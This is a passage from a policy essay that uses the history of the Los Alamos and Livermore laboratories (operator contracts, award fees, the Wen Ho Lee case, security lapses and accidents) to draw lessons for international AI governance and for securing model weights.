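The essay proposes that governments first agree on "red lines", things that no developer may do, and then create an agency to verify compliance. The idea has some momentum. Companies promised at the Seoul summit to define intolerable risks, China's premier has said that AI needs a red line, and Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, who run OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have called for a body like the IAEA. The EU likewise set rules first, passing its AI Act before it set up an office to enforce it and before experts had worked out all the technical thresholds.

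Frazier argues in *Prioritizing International AI Research* that an international research body should come before regulation because it has the best chance of detecting AI's risks. Inspectors have to know which abilities are dangerous and how to test for them, and at present the companies know most about that. This is a good case for a testing laboratory but a weaker one for a laboratory that builds frontier models, since researchers can learn a great deal by studying existing models.

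Others want both a shared laboratory and an international inspectorate. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) proposes that only countries that accept inspections could import large numbers of advanced chips. The laboratory would carry out the frontier training runs, and the inspectorate would supervise how it distributed the models. Belfield combines the two in much the same way. The inspectors would then have one large site to watch instead of many, and the laboratory would get the ban on outside training that it needs to reduce racing.

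Belfield recalls that President Eisenhower originally proposed an international bank to take custody of fissile material, and that this proposal turned into the IAEA. States that would not give up their uranium and plutonium were willing to let inspectors count some of it. That suggests an AI inspectorate would be easier to create than a shared laboratory. Its inspectors would have a harder job than nuclear inspectors, though, because there is not yet a reliable way to measure how dangerous a model is, whereas plutonium can be weighed.

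## What changed when Los Alamos and Livermore got new managers

The arguments for universities, states, companies and consortia all assume that it matters who runs a laboratory. The nearest thing to an experiment began in June 2006. The University of California (UC) had run Los Alamos alone until then, when a company owned jointly by UC, the construction and engineering firm Bechtel and two other businesses took over. A similar company took over Livermore in October 2007. The buildings, the weapons work and the sponsor, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), stayed the same, and so did most of the scientists. Lockheed Martin ran Sandia throughout, so Sandia can serve as a rough control. If something went wrong at all three laboratories, the new operators probably didn't cause it.

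The effects of the new management are hard to separate from those of other changes. NNSA had been tightening its oversight, particularly after Los Alamos suspended work for months in 2004 over security and safety lapses, and money was short. The switch also brought profit, industrial managers, much higher fees and new tax costs all at once, while UC remained a part-owner and nominated the directors. The two new companies shared most of their owners and many of their board members, so they provide little more evidence than one company would.

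The government also changed what it asked of the laboratories. Four years after the handover, Lucibella and Levine interviewed staff for *It's a Bumpy Ride to Private Management for Los Alamos, Livermore*, an article in the American Physical Society's newspaper. Terry Wallace, who was in charge of science at Los Alamos, said that federal expectations were "extraordinarily different from May 31 to June 1, 2006". Officials had said during the bidding that they wanted good stewards of science, but the yearly contract rewarded compliance with regulations, and "there are no DOE regulations about science". Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, said the system was already broken when he left. He blamed the later decline on excessive security concerns and the creation of NNSA as well as on the for-profit contract.

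### What the change cost

The clearest effects were financial. Most of the figures below come from Lucibella and Levine. The pension figures come from the National Research Council, which studied the three laboratories on Congress's orders.

| | Los Alamos | Livermore |
|---|---|---|
| Highest yearly fee under UC alone | $7.65 million (1998) | $6.75 million (2005) |
| Fee in 2008 | $63 million | $30.9 million |
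| Fee in 2009 | $72 million | $47 million |
| Payments to the state | $74–91 million a year | $87,000 (2009) |
| Federal contribution to the new pension fund | $30 million | $30 million |
| Job losses by 2010 | No significant layoffs | About 440 layoffs and almost 1,500 buyouts |

NNSA raised the management fees to attract industrial bidders, and they settled at around $60 million a year for Los Alamos and $40 million for Livermore. New Mexico also taxes the receipts of private contractors, from which UC had been exempt as a public institution. At Los Alamos, this tax cost more than the fee. The new operator incurred it because of its legal status, regardless of how well it managed the laboratory.

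The National Research Council put the combined effect on the laboratories' budgets at around $100 million a year, though it found before-and-after comparisons difficult. George Miller, then Livermore's director, estimated that the change had added $130 million to overheads there, while the council estimated $70 million. These estimates are equivalent to between 6% and 11% of the $1.15 billion Livermore received from the Department of Energy (DOE) for science and engineering in fiscal year 2010.

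The change of manager may have cost taxpayers less than it cost the laboratory. NNSA's office at Livermore told the council that the government's savings on contributions to UC's pension system offset much of the increase in fees and pension costs. The government kept those savings, while Livermore had to cover the increase from its own budget.

Livermore's workforce fell from about 9,000 to 7,000. Of the 440 people it laid off between 2006 and 2008, about 150 were scientists and engineers, and most of those scientists had worked there for at least 20 years. A spokesperson blamed the costs of the transition, a lower budget, inflation and rising medical bills. Los Alamos had a larger fee and a far larger tax bill but avoided mass layoffs, so the new contract can't fully explain Livermore's job losses, though it did leave the lab less able to absorb a budget cut.

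### Fewer papers from Livermore

Critics of the new managers often cite a fall in the number of peer-reviewed papers by Livermore's scientists, from 1,400 in 2005 to about 800 in 2010. The figures appear in an article by the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who cites "Upton, 2011". A reader copied the passage into *and battery* (2011), a thread on the discussion site MetaFilter. Another article, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, credits the same figures to the Bay Area edition of The New York Times. Both articles probably rely on one newspaper story, so the figures are less well established than their repetition suggests.

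If the publication figures are right, job losses could account for roughly half of the drop in Livermore's papers. The laboratory had lost more than a fifth of its staff, and if papers had fallen in proportion, it would have published about 1,090 in 2010. The rest of the drop might reflect lower morale, more paperwork, a shift toward classified work or a different way of counting.

Los Alamos's record makes it harder to blame the type of operator. The laboratory reported 2,079 peer-reviewed papers in fiscal year 2011, its highest total since 2006, according to figures the National Research Council reproduced. Bechtel and UC were the main partners at both laboratories, but Los Alamos had kept its scientists.

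Paper counts are also a poor measure of quality. A later National Academies review judged materials research at the laboratories to be good but raised concerns about the long term because the experts were scattered across each organization. Over the previous decade, other scientists had cited Livermore's papers in chemistry and materials more often than the average for those fields. Some of Livermore's best-known work has since taken place under its for-profit operator. In fiscal year 2025, the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser for fusion experiments, produced a record 8.6 megajoules of energy from about 2 megajoules of laser light, according to NNSA's *Lawrence Livermore National Security, LLC Performance Evaluation Report* (2025). UC deserves part of the credit because it ran the laboratory for most of the years it took to build the laser.

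### Did the new managers damage the science?

Gusterson (2011), who had studied weapons scientists since 1987, thought their own government was doing them more harm than antinuclear protesters ever had. *The assault on Los Alamos National Laboratory* describes three stages of decline, beginning with the reaction to the Wen Ho Lee case in 1999, when officials and journalists treated one scientist's offense as typical of the laboratory. Lee's colleagues were horrified by what he had done, and one compared it to "driving 80 miles per hour in a school zone".

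Gusterson argues that officials blamed a culture of arrogance for problems that had practical causes. Los Alamos had trouble keeping track of secret computer disks because scientists spread over several mesas had to return them to a central store. Livermore had moved much of its secret data to a system without disks. New security rules also took people away from their work. Gusterson found one of the country's most senior warhead designers going through his files to stamp "secret" on the second-to-last page of every report, in case the last page fell off.

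In Gusterson's account, the second stage was a harsh director and the 2004 shutdown, and the third was the arrival of the new operators. He says the new managers pursued bonuses by avoiding safety and security lapses and took little interest in research. *Structure, not scientists to blame for Los Alamos failings* (2011), his publisher's summary, adds that they discouraged scientists from raising concerns that might affect those bonuses. It also claims that Bechtel raised the management fee tenfold to boost its profits. The fee at Los Alamos did rise by about that much, but NNSA, not Bechtel, decided to increase it.

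Much of this evidence suggests that the choice of operator doesn't explain the decline. UC was in charge during the first two stages, so by Gusterson's account the decline began seven years before Bechtel arrived. UC also ran both laboratories when Los Alamos, but not Livermore, was losing track of disks. Gusterson makes a good case that politicians and administrators damaged Los Alamos, but a weaker one that a company did more damage than a university would have under the same pressure.

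A National Research Council committee studied all three laboratories. It interviewed staff at every level and held public sessions at Los Alamos and Livermore that managers agreed not to attend. People at both sites complained about the new contracts, but many of the worst problems also existed at Sandia, where the operator had not changed. The committee therefore concluded that the contracts had not caused those problems.

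It blamed the relationship with NNSA, which it called "broken". Staff at all three laboratories said that NNSA now told them how to do the work as well as setting the goals. In one case headquarters tried to overrule a laboratory's scientific judgment, and a congressional report later opposed the order. Scientists needed approval to work at home or take a computer off the premises, and getting an experiment approved could be so onerous that they ran fewer experiments. Distrust that began with the failures at Los Alamos had spread to the other two laboratories.

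This comparison of the laboratories is the best reason to prefer the council's diagnosis to Gusterson's. It is less useful for judging whether the pursuit of fees had distorted research. The committee asked repeatedly for examples of this and found none, which is fairly persuasive, but it also relied on assurances from the three directors, whose employers earned the fees. And some of the people who spoke to Lucibella and Levine insisted on anonymity because they feared repercussions at work.

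Staffing figures were mildly reassuring. Turnover was about 4% a year at Los Alamos and had peaked at around 5% at Livermore after the layoffs. Los Alamos had more postdoctoral researchers than ever. But the economy was weak, and unhappy scientists may have had nowhere else to work. A senior manager at Livermore, quoted in the Bulletin article as saying "I don't see many lights on at night any more," said people were staying but no longer working long hours.

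The council found that the new contracts had harmed science by adding costs that the laboratories had to cover with money they could have spent on research. The evidence for this is much stronger than for the idea that managers neglected science to earn bonuses.

Later events cast doubt on one of the council's recommendations. The council wrote that safety and security systems had improved so much that they "no longer need special attention", and urged NNSA and the laboratories to look for ways to spend less on them. Within about two years, Los Alamos had halted most work in its plutonium facility over safety problems, and a drum of nuclear waste it had packed had burst in an underground repository. Congress had asked the committee to assess how well the laboratories managed science, and the committee was poorly placed to vouch for their safety.

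### How award fees work

The operators received most of their new money as an award fee, which depends on NNSA's yearly rating. At Livermore in 2011, 70% of the fee depended on performance and the rest was fixed. Before each year, NNSA sets goals and assigns a sum of money to each. Its officials then gather evidence from headquarters, the office at the site and the operator's own monitoring system. They rate the operator on each goal, and a senior official decides how much it has earned. A rating of "excellent" earns 91–100% of the available money, and "very good" earns 76–90%.

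Supporters of award fees can argue that even a small deduction should hurt the operator. The government reimburses the operator's costs, so the owners' profit comes from the fee, and other agencies look at past ratings when they award contracts.

In practice the deductions are usually small. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, examined 239 yearly evaluations of DOE's operators from fiscal years 2006 to 2016. In *Performance Evaluations Could Better Assess Management and Operating Contractor Costs* (2019), GAO reports that the operators generally received more than 90% of the money available. An operator received half or less only three times, because of a major accident or failures of safety or security.

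The operators' high marks may reflect generous marking as well as good work. GAO has listed aspects of the department's contract management as vulnerable to waste and fraud since 1990, and NNSA's largest projects were still on the list at the time of GAO's review. GAO also found that the evaluations for 2016 averaged 67 pages, of which about one dealt with cost, and that NNSA had no clear written procedure for tracing a rating back to the evidence. More recently, Exchange Monitor's *Most NNSA primes get high performance marks for fiscal 2025* reports that the operator of Savannah River, in South Carolina, was rated "very good" overall in a year when NNSA said the operator had "underperformed" on construction of a plutonium plant.

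The National Research Council found that typically 10% or less of the performance fee depended on the quality of science and engineering. The share at Livermore was still 10% in fiscal year 2025, when NNSA tied $5.1 million of the award fee to science. *What NNSA’s FY 2025 Performance Evaluation Report Tells Us About Lawrence Livermore*, by Tri-Valley CAREs, a local group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, puts the whole award fee at $51.1 million. If Livermore's science rating had fallen from perfect to the bottom of "very good", the operator would have lost about $1.2 million.

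NNSA's managers told the council that the award fee did not significantly motivate the laboratories. That supports the council's view that fees had not distorted research, but it also makes it less clear what the government gained by paying them. The higher fees did attract industrial bidders, though there is little sign that they changed how anyone behaved afterwards.

The length of the contract gives the sponsor more leverage. Under some contracts, an operator with high enough ratings earns an extra year, which is worth far more to the operator than a few points of fee. NNSA weakened this incentive at Los Alamos when it granted the consortium an extra year by waiver, partly in recognition of its "acceptance of full responsibility and accountability for problems". The consortium still eventually lost the contract because of poor ratings.

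Outsiders had trouble judging any of this at the time. Until 2008 they could read detailed evaluations of the laboratories, each more than 50 pages long. From 2009 the new operators released only one-page summaries, citing commercial confidentiality. The public can now read long versions again, with some passages blacked out.

### A nonprofit operator and lighter rules

Triad's arrival at Los Alamos in 2018 allows a second comparison, between a nonprofit operator there and a for-profit one at Livermore, but their ratings are similar. Triad earned 91% of its award fee in fiscal year 2024, according to *Fiscal Year (FY) 2024 Award Fee Determination* (Robbins, 2024), and 89% in 2025. Livermore's operator earned 91% in 2025, and Honeywell's subsidiary at Sandia earned 92%, according to NNSA's *SNL FY 2025 Performance Evaluation Report* (2026). Either the type of operator makes little difference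 or the ratings are too generous to show a difference.

In its *Triad National Security, LLC Performance Evaluation Report* (2025), NNSA praised Triad for meeting its targets for plutonium pits, the cores of warheads, and for delivering the first pit fit for the stockpile almost three months early. But Triad's construction projects ran late and over budget, and its plutonium facility had equipment failures and breaches of operating rules. Triad also carried out only five of ten planned experiments at a facility that X-rays mock weapons as they explode. Livermore received better marks for operations, but it does not manufacture pits, so the difference is weak evidence about the effect of profit.

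Less money also seems to depend on Triad's rating. NNSA attached $2.8 million to Triad's science goal. If that was a tenth of the total, as at Livermore, Triad could earn an award fee of about $28 million, a little over half of what Livermore's operator could earn. Triad's rating is slightly lower, but its job is much harder, so the difference doesn't show that a smaller fee produces worse work.

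NNSA could make fees more effective by attaching them to particular projects. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026) explains that the agency can list a large project separately in a contract and give it its own fee plan and evaluation. An operator could then lose fees on a failing plant, and good work elsewhere would not make up for the loss. NNSA had done this for only five of the 21 large projects under way in June 2026, and its officials said separate plans need more staff time.

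On 13 August 2026, DOE announced changes that loosen its directives on how operators run the laboratories, weapons plants and other sites. DOE's *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026) says the changes will give scientists more time for research while keeping strict safety and security standards. The department cites three decades of advice from outside reviewers, including the National Academies, that its rules were needlessly complicated.

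Patty Murray and Marcy Kaptur, senior Democrats on the congressional committees that fund the Department of Energy, fear that it has gone too far in changing its directives. In a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), they count 46 revised directives and four canceled ones. They say the changes abolish standardized reporting of accidents and injuries and formal procedures for settling disputes. The National Research Council had wanted fewer approvals, but also a better way to resolve technical disagreements between the laboratories and NNSA.

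According to Murray and Kaptur, the department says its new approach judges operators by their results instead of their compliance with procedures. That makes good measurement more important, but two weeks after the announcement GAO reported that the department did not have enough of it. Operators partly monitor their own performance, and GAO's *DOE Contracting* (2026) calls for clearer expectations of the systems they use to do so. *GAO Urges DOE to Set Clearer Standards for Cleanup Oversight* (Camden, 2026) reports that the department has no clear criteria for judging those systems at the nuclear cleanup sites GAO examined, which included Los Alamos.

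The department says it worked with laboratory leaders on the new directives. On 20 November, Murray and Kaptur asked its inspector general to investigate how much influence the operators had and whether they had drafted any of the rules.

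## Which arrangements kept secrets

Security scandals at Los Alamos helped end the University of California's (UC) long run as its sole operator and left many people thinking that universities are bad at keeping secrets. That conclusion needs checking, because one organization may employ a spy while others vet him and guard the site.

### Spies at wartime Los Alamos

During the Second World War, the University of California employed most of the civilian scientists at Los Alamos, but the Army ran security. Its officers investigated the staff, guarded the fences and censored the mail. At least four people there spied for the Soviet Union anyway.

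| Spy | Job | Employer | Who vetted him | What he passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Physicist | British government | MI5, the British security service | A detailed description of the plutonium bomb |
| Theodore Hall | Physicist | UC, then the Army | Army | A separate account of how the bomb worked |
| David Greenglass | Machinist | Army | Army | Rough sketches of parts |
| Oscar Seborer | Engineer | Army | Army | Unknown |

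UC employed only one of the four, and only until the Army drafted him. Fuchs, a refugee from Germany, came with a British team, and General Groves relied on British assurances that its members were trustworthy. MI5 had heard that Fuchs was a communist but judged the risk acceptable.

Fuchs knew so much partly because Oppenheimer let scientists discuss the whole project at weekly meetings instead of limiting each of them to his own task. Critics of universities can fairly say that this academic habit made the leak worse, though it probably also helped the scientists finish the bomb sooner.

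Spies also got into places that no university ran. George Koval, a Soviet agent whom the Army had drafted, worked at a plant in Dayton, Ohio, where the chemical company Monsanto made polonium for the bomb's trigger. After the war Fuchs went on spying from Harwell, an atomic research laboratory that the British government ran directly.

### What Wen Ho Lee copied

The case that did UC the most harm began in X Division, the part of Los Alamos that designed thermonuclear weapons. Wen Ho Lee wrote simulation codes there. The laboratory had divided its computer system into a secure part, for people with a high-level clearance, and an open part with links to the internet. Scientists sometimes needed to move unclassified work from one to the other, so the laboratory provided a machine for that.

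In 1993 and 1994 Lee typed a command that labeled secret files as unclassified, and sent them through that machine. His own computer had no tape drive, so he copied the files to tape on a colleague's computer in another division. By 1997 the laboratory let staff attach tape drives to secure computers, and Lee made one more tape directly. The work took nearly 40 hours over 70 days, according to *Statement for the Record* (Reno and Freeh, 2000), the testimony of the attorney general and the FBI's director.

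Lee copied more than 800 megabytes, the equivalent of 400,000 pages, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Report on the Government's Handling of the Investigation and Prosecution* (2001). The files included design codes, the exact dimensions and materials of modern warheads, and results from more than 1,000 nuclear tests, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee.

Much of the blame belongs to the laboratory, and so to UC. In 1986 Department of Energy (DOE) inspectors warned that any authorized user at one of the weapons laboratories could move secret files to the open part of the system without detection. The warning appears in *Management and Planning*, a chapter of the 1999 report to President Clinton by former senator Warren Rudman's panel. The computers at Los Alamos recorded Lee's steps under his personal number, but his files stayed on the open system for up to six years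 before anyone noticed. In January 1999, after Lee had lost his access, the computer help desk restored it because nobody had told the staff why he had lost it, and he used it to delete files.

The government had better chances to stop him. In 1994 it learned that Lee had apparently helped Chinese scientists with computer codes, but nobody examined his computer. In 1997 the Justice Department turned down the FBI's request to put him under surveillance. In December 1998 the security company Wackenhut gave him a lie detector test for DOE and wrongly reported that he had passed. Lee later said the tapes were still in his office that day.

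Pelfrey adds that the FBI had told the laboratory's director, John Browne, to leave Lee in his sensitive job. The bureau had a reason for this, because a suspect who stays in place may produce more evidence. But he may also steal more secrets. PFIAB's *Assessments*, another chapter of the Rudman report, found that the government had no regular way to decide between the two. (PFIAB was the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which Rudman chaired.)

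### A flawed prosecution

The FBI had been looking for the source of an earlier leak to China. In 1995 American intelligence obtained a Chinese document with secret details of seven US warheads, including the W-88. Many military bodies and private contractors had held key information about the W-88 since at least 1983, but the investigators considered only bomb designers at the laboratories. The Congressional Research Service's *China* reports that in 2000 the search moved to missile secrets and the Defense Department. Nobody showed that the W-88 secrets leaked from Los Alamos, let alone that Lee gave them away.

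Prosecutors charged Lee with 59 counts of mishandling secrets but never with espionage. He spent 278 days in jail, much of it in solitary confinement, while politicians used the case against one another. The FBI's lead agent had to correct false testimony he had given at a bail hearing. In September 2000 Lee pleaded guilty to one count, and Judge James Parker apologized to him for the way the government had held him.

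Reno and Freeh defended the deal as the best way to find out what had happened to seven missing tapes. Just before the hearing, Lee revealed that he had also made copies, so there might have been 14 or more. He said he had thrown the tapes away, and the FBI dug up part of the local landfill without finding them. The Senate Judiciary Committee thought the government could have had almost as good a deal nine months earlier.

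Experts also disagreed about what the files were worth. A senior Los Alamos official testified that they could "change the global strategic balance" in the hands of someone who knew how to use them, while the defense's experts argued that much of the material was already public. The Congressional Research Service describes the information as not classified when Lee handled it, but Reno and Freeh insisted that it had been secret all along. The government's conduct makes its account harder to trust. Still, Lee had made a private copy of files he had no right to take, and if no foreign government got the tapes, that was luck.

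### Whom the Rudman report blamed

Rudman's four-member panel had 90 days to complete its work. According to PFIAB (1999), it interviewed more than 100 witnesses and reviewed more than 700 documents. One member, Sidney Drell, had chaired UC's own council on the laboratories, so the panel had some connection to the university.

The panel blamed the Department of Energy (DOE) most, calling it "a dysfunctional bureaucracy" that could not reform itself, in findings reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *Science at Its Best, Security at Its Worst* (1999). DOE had had nine secretaries in 22 years, and officials who disliked a reform could wait for the next secretary. When the panel asked senior officials who they reported to, they usually answered, "It depends." DOE's spending on security had fallen by about a third in a decade. In 1997 it budgeted $3.7 million for counterintelligence but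 spent only $2.3 million.

The panel found a "culture of arrogance" at both the laboratories and headquarters, along with careless computer security and document-tracking systems that periodically lost thousands of documents. In the 1970s, designs of advanced weapons turned up on public library shelves at Los Alamos. In a more recent case, laboratory officials at first refused to fix a weakness because nobody had estimated how likely a loss was.

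Many of these faults also occurred outside the laboratories UC ran. The panel found chronic problems at all the weapons laboratories, including company-run Sandia. A report to the energy secretary found that all three laboratories requested clearances for every employee, even when the job did not require one, and that DOE granted them. In 1994 DOE headquarters excused both Los Alamos and Sandia from many background checks on foreign visitors. If university management had been the main cause, Sandia should have done clearly better, but the panel did not report that it did.

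The report is stronger evidence of weak defenses than of theft. The panel found hard evidence of only "sporadic penetrations" by foreign intelligence services and thought the full damage might never be known. Its main recommendation was to give the weapons laboratories a new sponsoring agency, and Congress responded by creating the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA).

### Lost drives and imaginary disks

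In June 2000 Los Alamos discovered that two hard drives were missing from a kit for dealing with nuclear emergencies. They had disappeared around the time a wildfire closed the laboratory. About two weeks later they turned up behind a copy machine, apparently untouched. DOE, which had recently given the laboratory its top rating for security, proposed removing all responsibility for security from UC, but Congress did not support the idea.

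Four years later, on 7 July 2004, staff reported two secret computer disks missing. A week after that, a laser partly blinded a student. The director, Pete Nanos, suspended nearly all work at Los Alamos on 16 July. GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005) explains that the disks had never existed. Employees had entered numbers for them in the inventory by mistake and later falsified the records to hide the error. The laboratory suspended or fired more than a dozen people over the two incidents, according to Physics Today's *Missing magazines highlight staff distrust of Los Alamos management*.

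Low-risk work restarted within about a month, but the last activities did not fully resume until May 2005. NNSA responded with what it called the largest fee reduction in the history of the national laboratories (NNSA 2005).

| UC's fee for fiscal year 2004 | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Maximum | 8.7 |
| Lost because NNSA rated operations "unsatisfactory" | −2.1 |
| Further penalty | −3.0 |
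| Not earned for other reasons | −0.7 |
| Paid | 2.9 |

UC therefore received $5.8 million less than the maximum. A more realistic estimate of what the scandal cost UC is $3.9 million, the drop from the year before, when it earned $6.8 million, according to The Spokesman-Review.

The laboratory estimated that the shutdown cost $121 million, and NNSA estimated at most $370 million. If a group's pay came to $10,000 a day and 40% of its work was low-risk, the laboratory counted $6,000 a day as lost once the low-risk work restarted, while NNSA counted the full $10,000 until everything had restarted. The laboratory also left out some support costs, which would have raised its estimate to about $155 million. GAO trusted neither figure, because the laboratory had not recorded how people spent their time.

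The missing $5.8 million in fees equals 4.8% of the lower estimate and 1.6% of the higher one. NNSA agreed to reimburse nearly all the rest. It disputed $14.3 million, and if UC had lost the whole dispute, its share would have risen to between 5% and 17%. A company on the same terms would have had the same protection, so these figures show a flaw in the contract rather than in universities.

Some of the money spent on the shutdown paid for useful work. About four-fifths of the laboratory's cost estimate was pay for people who were still at work. They identified more than 3,400 safety and security problems, and some caught up on papers and planning. But a search across the whole department for two disks that never existed cost other sites another $13.2 million.

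### Companies and government agencies

In October 2006, four months after a new consortium took over Los Alamos, police searching a subcontractor's home for drugs found secret documents and a thumb drive from the laboratory. GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008) reports that DOE proposed to fine the University of California, the previous manager, $3 million and the consortium $300,000. DOE evidently blamed the university for most of what had gone wrong.

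Later lapses were harder to blame on the years when UC ran Los Alamos alone. *Another Security Breach at Los Alamos*, a list by the watchdog group POGO, reports that in 2007 a member of the new company's board sent highly classified information in an unprotected email. Nextgov's *Los Alamos National Lab again under fire for weak computer security* (2009) reported that government auditors had found that year that users of the secret network could open more files than their jobs required. Lee had exploited a similar weakness.

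The most embarrassing break-in of the period happened at a company-run plant. In July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at Y-12 in Tennessee. They painted slogans and splashed blood on the building where the United States stores its weapons-grade uranium. Security cameras had been out of order for months, and the guards reacted slowly because they were used to false alarms.

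Bechtel and Babcock & Wilcox, which also had stakes in the Los Alamos company, managed Y-12 and maintained its alarms. A successor to Wackenhut, the company that had misread Lee's lie detector test, supplied the guards. The activists took nothing, and stealing uranium would have been much harder for them than copying files was for Lee. But the incident shows that hiring industrial managers does not guarantee even good physical security.

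Government agencies that specialize in secrecy have done no better. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, sold secrets to Moscow for nine years before his arrest in 1994. Robert Hanssen was spying for Moscow inside the FBI while the bureau was investigating Lee. Rudman's panel had suggested the National Security Agency (NSA) as one model for a new weapons agency. In 2013 Edward Snowden, who worked there for a contractor, copied a vast number of NSA files and gave many to journalists.

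The CIA's worst loss of data resembles Lee's case most closely. In 2016 Joshua Schulte, a CIA programmer, copied the agency's secret hacking tools, and WikiLeaks began publishing material about them the next year. An internal review found that staff had shared administrators' passwords and that the agency had no effective controls on removable drives. It concluded that if a foreign state had stolen the tools and kept quiet, the CIA might never have known.

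### Why counting scandals misleads

Los Alamos's own figures show how easily a count of incidents can make a new operator look better than it is. Government Executive's *Los Alamos National Lab improves information security* (2008) gives the yearly number of incidents that exposed secrets or may have exposed them.

| Year | Incidents | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 14 | UC |
| 2004 | 16 | UC |
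| 2005 | 18 | UC |
| 2006 | 5 | UC, then the consortium from June |
| 2007 | 4 | Consortium |

Laboratory officials cited the fall as progress, but GAO thought the period too short to show a trend. The big drop also came in fiscal year 2006, and UC was still in charge for eight months of that year. The 2007 figure covers only nine months, so the monthly rate was slightly higher than in 2006. The figures must be for fiscal years, which begin in October, because they add up to GAO's total of 57 for October 2002 to June 2007.

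The laboratory also had fewer classified items to lose. Its new managers told GAO that they had reduced the number of disks, drives and similar items from 87,000 to 4,472, but UC had made most of that reduction by March 2005, when about 20,000 remained. Los Alamos had about nine incidents for every 10,000 items in both 2005 and 2007. The rate is crude because many incidents involved paper or email, but it suggests that having fewer items to lose helped more than having a new operator.

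Uneven scrutiny also distorts the comparison. After 1999, a report of a missing disk at Los Alamos was national news even if the disk had never existed, while the same mistake at a less famous plant might not have reached a newspaper.

The most serious problem is undetected theft. The public did not learn about Hall until the 1990s, Koval until 2007 or Seborer until 2019, and each disclosure made the wartime record look worse. The known cases show that universities, companies and governments all leaked badly, and that authorized insiders did most of the known damage. With so much hidden, these cases cannot prove that universities leaked no more than the other two.

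### From Lee's tapes to model weights

An employee who stole a frontier model would be doing much the same thing as Lee, taking a file they needed access to for their job. Fences and guards, which the Rudman panel thought were the laboratories' best defenses, would make little difference.

The large size of model weights makes them slower to steal. If a server can send only one megabyte a second to the outside world, Lee's 800 megabytes would take about 13 minutes to leave, but a terabyte of weights would take nearly 12 days. That gives the owner time to notice the theft, provided that somebody is watching. The computers at Los Alamos recorded what Lee did, but investigators used the records only to reconstruct it afterwards.

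Lee's case also suggests that one body should be able to cut off a suspect's access at once, with an agreed way to consult the police first. Otherwise an AI company could be in Browne's position, with the FBI asking it to let a suspected thief keep access to the weights.

RAND's 2024 study of how to secure AI model weights offers the best-known scale for judging such defenses. It identifies 38 ways to steal weights and defines five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger kind of attacker than the last. The team sizes and budgets it gives for these attackers are rough guides.

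| Security level | Should usually stop | Scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, a few days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One expert, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading spy agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
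| 5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

A company can reach the lower of RAND's security levels with ordinary good security practice. Level 3 requires it to keep few copies of the model's weights, limit who can access them and monitor its staff. Level 5 would require it to keep the weights on isolated, heavily guarded machines. RAND's researchers thought no company could reach level 5 soon.

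### Where AI companies and universities stand

No outside body publishes ratings of the AI companies on this scale. In May 2025 Anthropic announced stronger protections, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems. It said they should stop criminal groups and most insiders, but not determined states or the most sophisticated insiders. If the protections worked as intended, they would put the company at about level 3.

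Some of the known cases at AI companies are discouraging. In 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their work, and the company did not tell the public. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centers. Like Lee, he got past the usual safeguards by changing the form of the files. He pasted the material into a notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into new files and uploaded them to a personal account.

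Later in 2026, researchers at a security startup used AI agents to break into Anthropic's business systems, and police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room. The engineer pleaded not guilty. Neither company found any sign that the intruders or the engineer had reached model weights. That is only partly reassuring, because the CIA did not notice its own loss until WikiLeaks published the evidence.

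The best-known leaks of model weights happened after companies had shared them. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, many of them at universities, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. In 2024 an employee at a customer of the French company Mistral leaked one of Mistral's models. Plans to share weights among universities or governments carry the same risk.

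University computing centers start from a weaker position than the AI companies because they exist to let thousands of researchers at other institutions log in remotely. In 2020 hackers with stolen logins broke into academic supercomputers across Europe, and several centers had to shut out their users, including the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, which later helped build Apertus. A center like these would struggle to meet level 2, let alone level 4, if it had to guard a model instead of publishing it.

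A university can still help run a secure site away from its campus, as the University of California does at Los Alamos in New Mexico. In 2025 OpenAI installed the weights of one of its models on Venado, a supercomputer at the laboratory. Los Alamos has armed guards, cleared staff and networks with no outside connection, a level of security no AI company can match. But OpenAI needed other copies in commercial data centers to serve its customers, and a thief could try to steal one of those instead.

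## Which arrangements kept people safe

Accidents are usually harder to hide than stolen files, because they leave injured workers and contaminated land. Safety records are still difficult to compare. A factory that processes plutonium by the ton has many more chances of a serious accident than a laboratory that handles a few kilograms, whoever runs them. Universities, companies, consortia and governments have all had bad accidents, so the causes of accidents are more informative than the number of them.

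### Accidents under every kind of operator

The first deaths at Los Alamos from work with plutonium came from criticality, which happens when enough of the metal comes close enough together to start a chain reaction. The burst of radiation can kill anyone nearby, though the metal doesn't explode like a bomb. In August 1945 Harry Daghlian, a young physicist, was stacking metal bricks around a plutonium core to see how near it was to criticality. He was working at night with only a guard present, which was against the rules, and he dropped a brick onto the core. Nine months later Louis Slotin was showing colleagues a similar experiment with the same core, using a screwdriver to keep a metal shell from closing over it. The screwdriver slipped. Each man died within a month of his accident. After Slotin's death the laboratory, which the University of California ran, stopped doing these experiments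 by hand, and operators worked the equipment by remote control from about a quarter of a mile away.

That made the experiments safer, but not the chemical work. In December 1958 Cecil Kelley switched on the stirrer in a tank that contained far more plutonium than anyone realized. The stirring changed the shape of the liquid enough to start a chain reaction, and he died a day and a half later. Malone (2017), in *A near-disaster at a federal nuclear weapons laboratory takes a hidden toll*, counts at least 60 accidental chain reactions worldwide, with 21 deaths. None of those deaths happened at Los Alamos after 1958.

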